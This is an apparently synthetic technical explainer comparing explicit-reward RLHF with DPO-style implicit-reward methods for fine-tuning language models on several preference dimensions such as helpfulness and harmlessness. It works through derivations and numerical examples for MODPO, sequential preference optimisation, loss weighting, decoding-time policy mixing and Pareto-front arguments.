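# Explicit and implicit rewards in fine-tuning language models on several preference dimensions: stability and results

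## Two ways to train a model on several preferences

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a language model. After pre-training, the model only continues text. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers, then train it further on human judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. These judgements can cover several separate criteria, called preference dimensions, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

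Developers can train a language model on preference judgements in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second network, the explicit reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model directly on the judged pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, and the reward is implicit in the language model's own probabilities. With several preference dimensions, RLHF normally needs a reward model for each and a rule for combining their scores. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Sequential Preference Optimization* that this destabilises training and gives worse results.

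### One prompt, two answers

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two answers to the prompt "How to become a serial killer". Answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while answer B follows the instruction more completely and is better structured. B is preferred for helpfulness and A for harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their crowdworkers first marked each answer in a pair as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk under any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the two answers on each criterion, treating the rankings as independent. If the rankings disagree, the pair goes into the two datasets in opposite orders. If the workers had given one overall verdict instead, each of them would have had to decide how much helpfulness outweighs how much harm, and the data would not have recorded how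 they decided.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of label on a larger scale in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Their 166,800 preference judgements include separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as single rankings in which the annotator weighs the two. Researchers use this family of datasets widely, but a harmlessness label marks only the safer of two answers, which may still be unsafe. A model that follows these labels can therefore move towards harmful answers. When *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied a GPT-4o mini safety filter to 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter classed 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe.

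### From comparisons to a score

Rankings have to become numbers before anyone can optimise them. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

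Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

To train a reward model $r_\phi$, developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

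where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset. The loss is small when the network scores the winner well above the loser. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, since only differences enter. That freedom looks like a nuisance here, but DPO depends on it.

Developers with two datasets train a separate network on each. Dai and colleagues trained one on the helpfulness rankings and another, which they call a cost model, on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model's loss also includes the safe and unsafe labels, which set the model's zero point at the border between harmless and harmful answers.

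### Reinforcement learning on the score

The language model in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Simply maximising the learned reward would be a mistake. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it trained on, and a policy that drifts far enough will find high-scoring text that nobody wants. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training:

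$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model. Text consists of discrete tokens, so ordinary gradients cannot pass from the score back through the sampled response. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses, scores them, and makes the better ones more probable.

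The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues first tested on simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Each update depends on the advantage, which measures how much better a sampled action did than expected. The expectation comes from a value function, in practice another network trained alongside the policy. Several updates on the same samples can push the policy much too far, so PPO clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to move the ratio outside that range. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the average was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or a penalty. The second average was negative because the policy ended far worse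 than random on one task.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that work), scores them all, and computes each advantage as the response's score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 get advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on prompts whose responses barely differ in score. Removing the division, however, gives less weight to hard prompts on which only a few responses succeeded.

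### Several scores at once

Both algorithms need a single number for each response. The standard way to get one from several reward models is linear scalarisation, a weighted sum:

$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y), \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_n = 1$$

The sum replaces $r$ in the KL-regularised objective, and the rest of the pipeline is unchanged. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call this multi-objective RLHF. Different weights give different models, and the aim is a set of models along the Pareto front, the outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Suppose three models score 7, 5 and 4 on helpfulness and 3, 6 and 5 on harmlessness. The third is off the front because the second beats it on both objectives. Which of the other two is better depends on the weights. The second has the higher weighted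 score with equal weights (5.5 against 5), while the first does with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness (6.2 against 5.2).

Choosing the weights is difficult. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) asks what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean, a fair question because two reward models need not share a scale. If one model's scores spread over ten points and the other's over one, equal weights give the first more influence on the combined reward.

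Developers can use constraints instead of adding rewards with fixed weights. Dai and colleagues maximise the helpfulness reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. They adjust the penalty on harm during training, raising it when the policy breaches the limit and lowering it otherwise. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) says there is no natural way to combine helpfulness and harmlessness into a single objective. It sets lower bounds on the secondary objectives and works directly from preference pairs. So a developer with several explicit reward models does not have to add them up with fixed weights, and if a fixed sum failed, that would not show that the reward models are bad.

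### The reward inside the policy

DPO starts from the same objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this objective has an exact analytical solution, which makes the separate reward model unnecessary.

Fix one prompt and write the objective as a sum over all possible responses:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big(r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)$$

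Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In these terms the objective equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

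This solution is of little direct use, because the partition function $Z(x)$ sums over every text the model could possibly write. But the equation also runs backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward-model loss into a loss on the policy:

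$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

Each term of the form $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is an implicit reward.

A numerical example shows the cancellation. In this example, the refusal A and the fuller answer B from before are the only possible responses. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8. The harmlessness rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Multiplying by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478 for A and leaves B at 0.8, so $Z$ is 2.278 and the optimal policy gives A 0.649 and B 0.351. The implicit rewards are 0.5 × ln(0.649/0.2) = 0.588 for A and 0.5 × ln(0.351/0.8) = −0.412 for B. Both are below the true rewards by $\beta \log Z$ = 0.412, which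 cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so their difference is still 1. If 73% of annotators call A the safer answer, this policy minimizes the DPO loss.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss on the pair is 0.693. At the optimal policy, the loss is 0.313 under a label where A is preferred and 1.313 under the helpfulness label, where B is preferred. Training on the two labels moves the same log ratio in opposite directions, and plain DPO cannot distinguish a disagreement between criteria from annotator noise. Multi-objective versions of DPO change the loss to handle this, for instance by adding a margin term that accounts for how the pair compares on the other dimensions.

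Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of this log-ratio form, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. RLHF and DPO therefore reach the same policy with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Any difference in stability or quality must come from finite data, imperfect optimisation, or a policy network that cannot represent the ideal solution.

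### What "unstable" can mean

Lou and colleagues claim that "explicit reward modeling on multiple preference dimensions will destabilize the fine-tuning process", and that this leads to sub-optimal performance. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as often unstable even with one reward model, and Zhou and colleagues say that conflicting objectives make the instability worse. Lou and colleagues, however, infer the instability from the performance of finished models. A GPT-4 judge preferred their model's answers to those of two RLHF-trained models more often than not. This is weak evidence about the training process, because a stable run can also produce a mediocre policy.

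*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed a set of stability measures and found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. One measure is drawdown, the drop in reward from the highest point so far. A run that climbs to 0.8 and then sinks to 0.5 has a drawdown of 0.3. Another measure, for reproducibility, is the interquartile range across training runs, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles at the same point in training. If the gap is narrow, one run is a fair guide to the next. These measures are still used, for example in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), which tests how the choice of reward function affects the consistency of training.

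The same problems appear in language-model training. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on sums of rewards. In a mathematics task that rewarded both correct answers and short ones, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps. In a tool-calling task, they plotted the median and interquartile range of five runs. A variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation learned to make correct calls but never converged on the required output format.

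Two other signs are specific to learning several things or learning from an imperfect score. One is that an objective can crowd out another. Liu and colleagues found that a model often maximises the easier reward however the rewards are weighted, a failure that the average of the two rewards can hide completely. This can also happen without an explicit reward model. When Lou and colleagues ran DPO on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, without protecting the earlier training, helpfulness dropped sharply.

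The last sign is overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for declines. Because the training curve shows only the rising reward, detecting the decline requires an independent measure, such as human ratings or a reward that the policy never trained on. DPO may also be susceptible. Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether a slight late decline in one of their runs was an example, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports that iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates new pairs from the current model, can become unstable in a way that often looks like overoptimisation.

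### Three separate ingredients

Lou and colleagues' claim also conflates three design choices: using a learned reward model, combining several scores, and using reinforcement learning. Multi-objective RLHF involves all three, so it is easy to blame one for problems caused by another, but researchers have built methods with every combination of these choices.

| Method | Learned reward model | Several scores | Reinforcement learning |
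|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on one dimension | no | no | no |
| Best of N: sample N answers, keep the highest-scoring | yes | no | no |
| PPO on a known true reward (Rafailov and colleagues) | no | no | yes |
| Ordinary RLHF | yes | no | yes |
| Sequential DPO with a margin (Lou and colleagues) | no | yes | no |
| DPO with a margin from reward models (Zhou and colleagues) | yes | yes | no |
| GRPO on rule-based tool-calling rewards (Liu and colleagues) | no | yes | yes |
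| Multi-objective RLHF | yes | yes | yes |

The tool-calling experiment does not fit the claim well. Its rewards are two fixed checks, one for the format of the output and one for whether the calls match the correct ones. Training still went wrong, and reward modelling was not the cause, because no network learned these rewards from human judgements.

Rafailov and colleagues tested reinforcement learning without the error a learned reward model introduces. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. PPO could use that classifier directly, but DPO still got more reward at the same distance from the reference model. PPO's lower reward therefore came from the algorithm itself or the particular implementations they ran, though the experiment had only one objective.

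Their theoretical analysis supports the same conclusion. The KL-regularised objective contains a normalising term that does not affect the optimal policy, but leaving it out can give the policy gradient a high variance. PPO can estimate the term with a value function, which is itself hard to train, whereas DPO needs no such baseline. This argument does not depend on the number of reward models.

Reinforcement learning can also benefit from fresher training data. PPO and GRPO learn from responses that the current policy has just written, while standard DPO learns from pairs collected beforehand. *DeepSeekMath* tested this factor without a reward model, by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Solutions from the initial model and the current model gave similar results early in training, but those from the current model gave clearly better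 results later. A comparison of DPO with PPO therefore changes the training data as well as the algorithm, unless the experimenter holds the data fixed.

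## Theory: how implicit methods handle several objectives

Standard DPO learns one reward from one set of labels. To cover several preference dimensions, researchers have either changed the loss or combined separately trained models. Most of these methods replace the single reward in the KL-regularised objective with a weighted sum of rewards, then rearrange the equation for its solution.

### One target for both routes

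The derivation of DPO works for any reward function, including the weighted sum that multi-objective RLHF maximises. With that sum in place of a single reward, the equation that links the reward to the best policy, now $\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}$, becomes

$$\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)$$

The log ratios of one policy can therefore represent the weighted sum of any number of rewards. If an implicit method and multi-objective RLHF use the same rewards, weights and $\beta$, they have the same optimal policy.

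A lemma in *RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows a closer match for a single reward. The reward-model loss of any reward function equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy, because both losses compare the same differences. The reward function with the lowest loss therefore leads to the policy with the lowest DPO loss. This holds for a dataset of any size, so a shortage of data does not by itself make the two methods give different results. With real networks, the results can differ because a reward model and a policy may generalise differently from the same pairs, and reinforcement learning may fail to find the optimal policy for the reward model.

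The lemma also assumes that a best reward function exists. If one answer wins every comparison it appears in, no best reward function exists, because widening the gap between its reward and those of the other answers always lowers the loss. The same problem arises for a flexible enough network when each pair has only one label. The result then depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

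### MODPO: a margin inside the loss

Zhou and colleagues call their method multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO). It trains the policy on the comparisons for one dimension, $k$, and brings in the other dimensions through a margin term. The labels depend only on $r_k$, while the policy has to represent the whole weighted sum, so the first step is to isolate $r_k$ in the equation above:

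$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x) - \sum_{i\neq k} w_i r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

When the rejected answer's reward is subtracted from the preferred answer's, $Z_{\mathbf{w}}$ cancels as it does in DPO. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the difference between the two log ratios:

$$\Delta_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

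The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\Delta_\theta - m\Big), \qquad m = \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i\neq k} w_i\big(r_i(x,y_w) - r_i(x,y_l)\big)$$

With $w_k = 1$ and all other weights at zero, this is the DPO loss. Otherwise, the margin $m$ subtracts the other dimensions' share from the policy's reward, and dividing by $w_k$ restores $r_k$ to its original scale. This division causes problems when $w_k$ is very small. Zhou and colleagues proved that a log ratio minus any fixed function can still represent every reward, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, so adding the margin does not rule out any reward function.

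Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5, and the preferred answer in a pair from the helpfulness data scores 2 points lower on harmlessness. The margin is (1/0.5) × 0.5 × (−2) = −2. At the start of training $\Delta_\theta$ is zero, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(2)$, or 0.127, compared with 0.693 for DPO. The gradient contains the factor $1-\sigma(2)$, which is about 0.12, compared with 0.5 for DPO.

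The factor is small because the model already gives this label a high probability. An untrained policy scores the two answers equally overall. If the preferred answer is 2 worse on harmlessness, it must be 2 better on helpfulness, and annotators would then choose it 88% of the time. If the preferred answer is instead 2 better on harmlessness, the model gives the label a probability of only 12%, and the factor rises to 0.88. The gradient also contains $\beta/w_k$, which is 0.2 here, compared with 0.1 in DPO. The size of the gradient on the log ratio in the first example is therefore 0.024, about half of DPO's 0.05.

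The update still pushes the policy towards the preferred answer. Suppose that this answer is really better by only 1 on helpfulness, so that 73% of annotators choose it. Its weighted reward is then 0.5 lower than the other answer's, and the ideal policy should favour the other answer. With many annotators per pair, MODPO pushes the policy in that direction, because the 73% of labels for the first answer are multiplied by a factor of only 0.12, while the 27% for the other answer are multiplied by 0.88. With one label per pair, there is no such average, and the policy has to learn the reversal from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

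### Where the margin comes from

MODPO still needs a separate margin model for each of the other dimensions, and developers must have these models before they train the policy. A margin model can be an explicit reward model or a policy.

Zhou and colleagues used both implicit and explicit margins. For their safety task, they first ran DPO on the harmlessness comparisons and computed the margin from that policy's log ratios. They then trained on the helpfulness comparisons. They also used the first policy as the end of the front where helpfulness has no weight and the MODPO loss is undefined. For long-form question answering, they used explicit reward models published by other researchers. Two of these models check relevance and factual accuracy, giving each part of a sentence +1 or −1, and a third scores completeness on a continuous scale. Zhou and colleagues also tried both kinds of margin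 on the safety task, and neither was clearly better.

A margin-based loss can also be used for tasks with no preference data. A developer labels pairs of answers at random and includes every reward in the margin. Random labels favour neither answer, so the loss is lowest when $\beta\Delta_\theta$ equals the difference in reward, which is the RLHF solution. Explicit reward models then supply all the information about quality, but training remains a simple classification task.

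Explicit reward models do not necessarily make training unstable. In MODPO, they score only the answers in a fixed dataset, so training does not reward the policy for generating new text that they wrongly score highly. Errors in the dataset scores still directly affect the margin.

### SPO: the previous round as the margin

In sequential preference optimisation (SPO), Lou and colleagues train on one dimension after another. Round one is ordinary DPO on the first dimension and turns the fine-tuned model $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. Round two maximises the second reward under two constraints:

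$$\max_{\pi_2}\;\mathbb{E}\,R_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_1)\le H_0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\,R_1\ge H_1$$

The policy must stay near $\pi_1$ and must keep the average first reward above a threshold. The usual way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a price. Here $\beta$ is the price of moving away from $\pi_1$ and $\alpha$ the value of a unit of $R_1$. The best policy is then

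$$\pi_2^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_2(x)}\,\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{\alpha R_1(x,y) + R_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Solving for $R_2$ leaves an unknown $R_1$, but round one has already produced it. DPO on the first dimension makes $R_1$ equal to $\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$, up to a term that cancels. Let $\phi_1$ be the difference in $\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$ between the preferred and rejected answers, and $\phi_2$ the same difference in $\log(\pi_2/\pi_1)$. The second-round loss is

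$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(\beta\phi_2 - \alpha\beta\phi_1\big)$$

SPO takes its margin from the previous round's log ratio and needs no separate margin model. Developers can save the earlier models' probabilities for the training pairs, so later rounds do not have to run those models again.

The gradient for each pair has the weight $\sigma(\alpha\beta\phi_1 - \beta\phi_2)$. If the answer preferred on the second dimension also has the higher first-round reward, $\phi_1$ is positive and the pair counts for more; if it has the lower reward, the pair counts for less. Lou and colleagues say that SPO keeps what it learned in round one because of this weighting, but the effect is mild with their settings, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1. When the preferred answer's first-round reward is lower by 2, the starting weight is $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 0.45, compared with 0.5 in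 plain DPO. The reward would have to be lower by 20 to bring the weight down to 0.12, as in the MODPO example.

Most of the protection in theory comes from the reference model. Since $\pi_1$ is itself proportional to $\pi_0\exp(R_1/\beta)$, substituting it into the solution for round two gives

$$\pi_2^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{(1+\alpha)R_1(x,y) + R_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

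Two-round SPO is MODPO with an implicit margin and weights in the ratio $1+\alpha$ to 1. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the first dimension gets 52% of the weight and the second gets 48%. The first dimension always gets at least half unless $\alpha$ is negative, so the order of the rounds also affects the weights. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 reduces the effective $\beta$ to 0.048, so the final policy can move further from $\pi_0$ than the setting of $\beta = 0.1$ suggests.

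Under the same equation, the ideal result of plain sequential DPO, which is SPO with $\alpha = 0$, gives both dimensions equal weight. Round two should therefore give up some of the first reward without forgetting the first dimension. Lou and colleagues nevertheless saw helpfulness fall sharply, and adding an $\alpha$ of only 0.1 helped a great deal. That change only moves the weights from 50:50 to 52:48, which is unlikely to explain the improvement, so the cause is probably in the estimates or in training. Their data may have contributed. They had added refusals as completely harmless answers, and if a refusal always wins on harmlessness, its reward has no finite value and longer training keeps pushing the policy towards it.

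With more rounds, the loss subtracts a log ratio for each earlier round. If $\alpha$ is the same throughout, older rounds have smaller coefficients. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the coefficients are $0.1\beta$, $0.09\beta$ and $0.081\beta$, from the most recent earlier round to the oldest. Older dimensions still don't count for less overall, because each reference model already contains everything before it. After four rounds, the ideal policy weights the dimensions 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, from first to last.

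### Weighting the DPO losses

A simpler method keeps the DPO loss and adds up its values on the separate datasets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LW}} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta;\mathcal{D}_i)$$

Loss weighting needs no margin model and no second round of training. Zhou and colleagues use it as a baseline, and *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses it to train one model that takes the weights as an input. Its optimum generally differs from that of a weighted reward, although it looks like the DPO counterpart of one.

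To see why, suppose that annotators compare the same two answers on every dimension and that a share $p_i$ prefers answer A on dimension $i$. The weighted loss is lowest when

$$\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta) = \sum_i w_i p_i$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ now compares A with B. Loss weighting averages the choice probabilities, while multi-objective RLHF and MODPO average the rewards behind them. The two averages can even favour different answers. Let A be safer than B by 6, with a weight of 0.3 on harmlessness, and let B be more helpful by 2, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness. The weighted reward favours A by 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.4. The choice probabilities for A are 99.8% on harmlessness and 11.9% on helpfulness. Their weighted average is 38%, so loss weighting favours B.

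Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so a severe harm counts for hardly more than a clear one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that loss weighting does worse than MODPO partly because it learns from two noisy datasets at once. The methods' different targets may be another reason, and more data would not remove that difference. When the datasets contain different pairs, the result also depends on how the network generalises from one set to the other.

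### Combining policies during generation

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, leave the trade-off until the model writes its answer. They start with one policy per dimension, each trained from the same reference model with the same $\beta$. Policy $\pi_i$ is then ideally proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)$. Raise each policy to the power of its weight and multiply. Because the weights sum to 1, the reference model appears exactly once:

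$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the optimal policy for the weighted reward. A developer can change the weights for each user without retraining, whereas MODPO requires training a new policy for each set of weights.

In the earlier example with a refusal, A, and a fuller answer, B, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.2, and training on harmlessness with $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 0.649. If helpfulness favours B by the same amount, training on helpfulness alone lowers the probability of A to 0.033. With equal weights the two rewards cancel, so the combined policy should match the reference model. The weighted products are 0.146 for A and 0.583 for B, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging the two probabilities would give A 0.34.

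Language models choose one token at a time, so Shi and colleagues apply the rule to each token. They take the weighted sum of the models' logits, the raw scores that a network gives to possible next tokens, and pick the token with the highest total. This is an approximation, because the exact formula weighs whole responses. The token with the highest total may lead to a passage to which one of the policies gives a very low probability. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this can reduce quality.

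Errors in the individual policies also carry over to the combined policy. Suppose that every policy's log probability for every response is within $L$ of the ideal value, and that both the trained and the ideal policies are within $C$ of the reference model in KL divergence. Shi and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between the combined policy and the ideal one is then at most $2e^{C}L$. This bound is 5.4 times $L$ for $C = 1$, but 40 times $L$ for $C = 3$. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as training moves the policies further from the reference model.

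The KL penalty also preserves the information needed to find a compromise between rewards. For example, one reward might give two answers 1 and −1, a second might give them −1 and 1, and both might give a third answer 0.5, making it the best compromise. Without a penalty, a policy trained on either reward would always produce that reward's highest-scoring answer, and the third answer could not be identified from the two policies' probabilities. The penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, so the ratio of that probability to the reference model's still reflects the answer's reward.

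Other researchers average the parameters of the trained networks, which takes less compute because only one model has to run. Shi and colleagues proved that parameter averaging has no comparable guarantee. In an attention layer, for example, reversing the signs of both the query and the key matrices leaves the output unchanged. Two networks that differ only in these signs compute the same function, but averaging them sets both matrices to zero.

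The product rule does not depend on how a developer trained the separate policies. Shi and colleagues applied it to PPO models as well as DPO models. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) build it into reinforcement learning with explicit rewards in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*. They train one policy per reward and another that imitates failures on any of the rewards, then subtract the failure policy's logits from the weighted sum of the other policies' logits. In their equations, each policy learns from its own signal, which avoids combining the rewards into one number. In their implementation, however, the policies share one network, with a learned prefix for each, and every reward still updates the shared parameters.

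### Why weighted sums can reach every trade-off

All these methods except loss weighting aim at a weighted sum of rewards, which can miss good compromises. Suppose a prompt has three answers, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of 10 and 0 for the first, 0 and 10 for the second, and 4 and 4 for the third. No answer is worse than another on both scores, so all three look like reasonable choices. But the third never has the highest weighted score. If the weights sum to 1, it always gets 4, while at least one of the others gets 5 or more.

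A policy, however, is a probability distribution. Giving the first two answers half the time each yields an average of 5 on both scores, which beats the third answer. This works in general because the average reward is linear in the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r_i(x,y) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r_i(x,y)$$

If a policy follows $\pi_a$ with probability $p$ and $\pi_b$ otherwise, each of its average rewards is the same mix of the average rewards of $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$. Every point on the line between two attainable points is therefore attainable too, so the set of attainable points is convex. Through any point on the edge of a convex set, one can draw a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the point is optimal, and for a point on the Pareto front none of the weights is negative.

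Average rewards of 5 and 5 might mean that the model gives a dangerous answer half the time. A developer who cannot accept this has a goal that is not linear in the average rewards.

Training maximises a weighted sum of average rewards minus a penalty, the general form that *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) analyses. Zhong and colleagues proved that weighted sums recover the whole Pareto front for RLHF and for DPO, provided that the model can represent every distribution over responses. Their proof assumes that a mixed policy's objective equals the average of the two original policies' objectives. This is true of the rewards but not of the KL penalty or the DPO loss, which depend on logarithms of probabilities. The conclusion still holds with a small change to the proof. For RLHF, the mixture's KL penalty is never larger than the average of the two policies' penalties, so the mixture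 does at least as well as the average. For DPO, the policies can be combined with the product rule from the previous section, which averages their log ratios. Because the DPO loss is convex in those ratios, the combined policy's loss is at most the average of the two losses.

The KL penalty also makes the intermediate points easier to reach. Without it, the best policy in the example jumps from always giving the first answer to always giving the second as the weight on helpfulness drops below 0.5. With a penalty of $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives the three answers equal probability, equal weights give the first two answers a probability of 42% each and the third 16%. A weight of 0.6 on helpfulness raises the first answer's probability to 79%. The policy changes smoothly, but a small change in the weights can still have a large effect, and evenly spaced weights may not give evenly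 spaced results. *SURF* (2026) therefore adjusts the weights so that the outcomes spread evenly along the front.

### When the network is too small

The argument holds only if the network can represent the mixed policies. If a network could give only one fixed answer to the prompt above, the answer with scores of 4 and 4 would be on its Pareto front, but it would not maximize any weighted sum of the scores.

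*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proved that weighted sums can miss Pareto optimal points in simple linear networks that predict several quantities through a shared hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best result at once. If it has fewer, the tasks compete for capacity. The attainable results then form several curved surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in a valley where the surfaces meet. In an example with three tasks and one hidden unit, the point with balanced performance is Pareto optimal, but every weighted sum scores some other point higher. The paper proposes randomisation as a remedy. For language models, this could mean choosing at random between two trained policies for each request, which achieves the mixture without a single network that represents it.

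Language models are much larger, but they also have to handle every prompt with the same parameters. Zhong and colleagues consider their assumption easy to satisfy because a language model can assign any probabilities to a sequence of tokens. That is plausible for one prompt but a strong demand for all prompts at once, especially as they train only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added parameters. They put a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model at nearly 20 million parameters.

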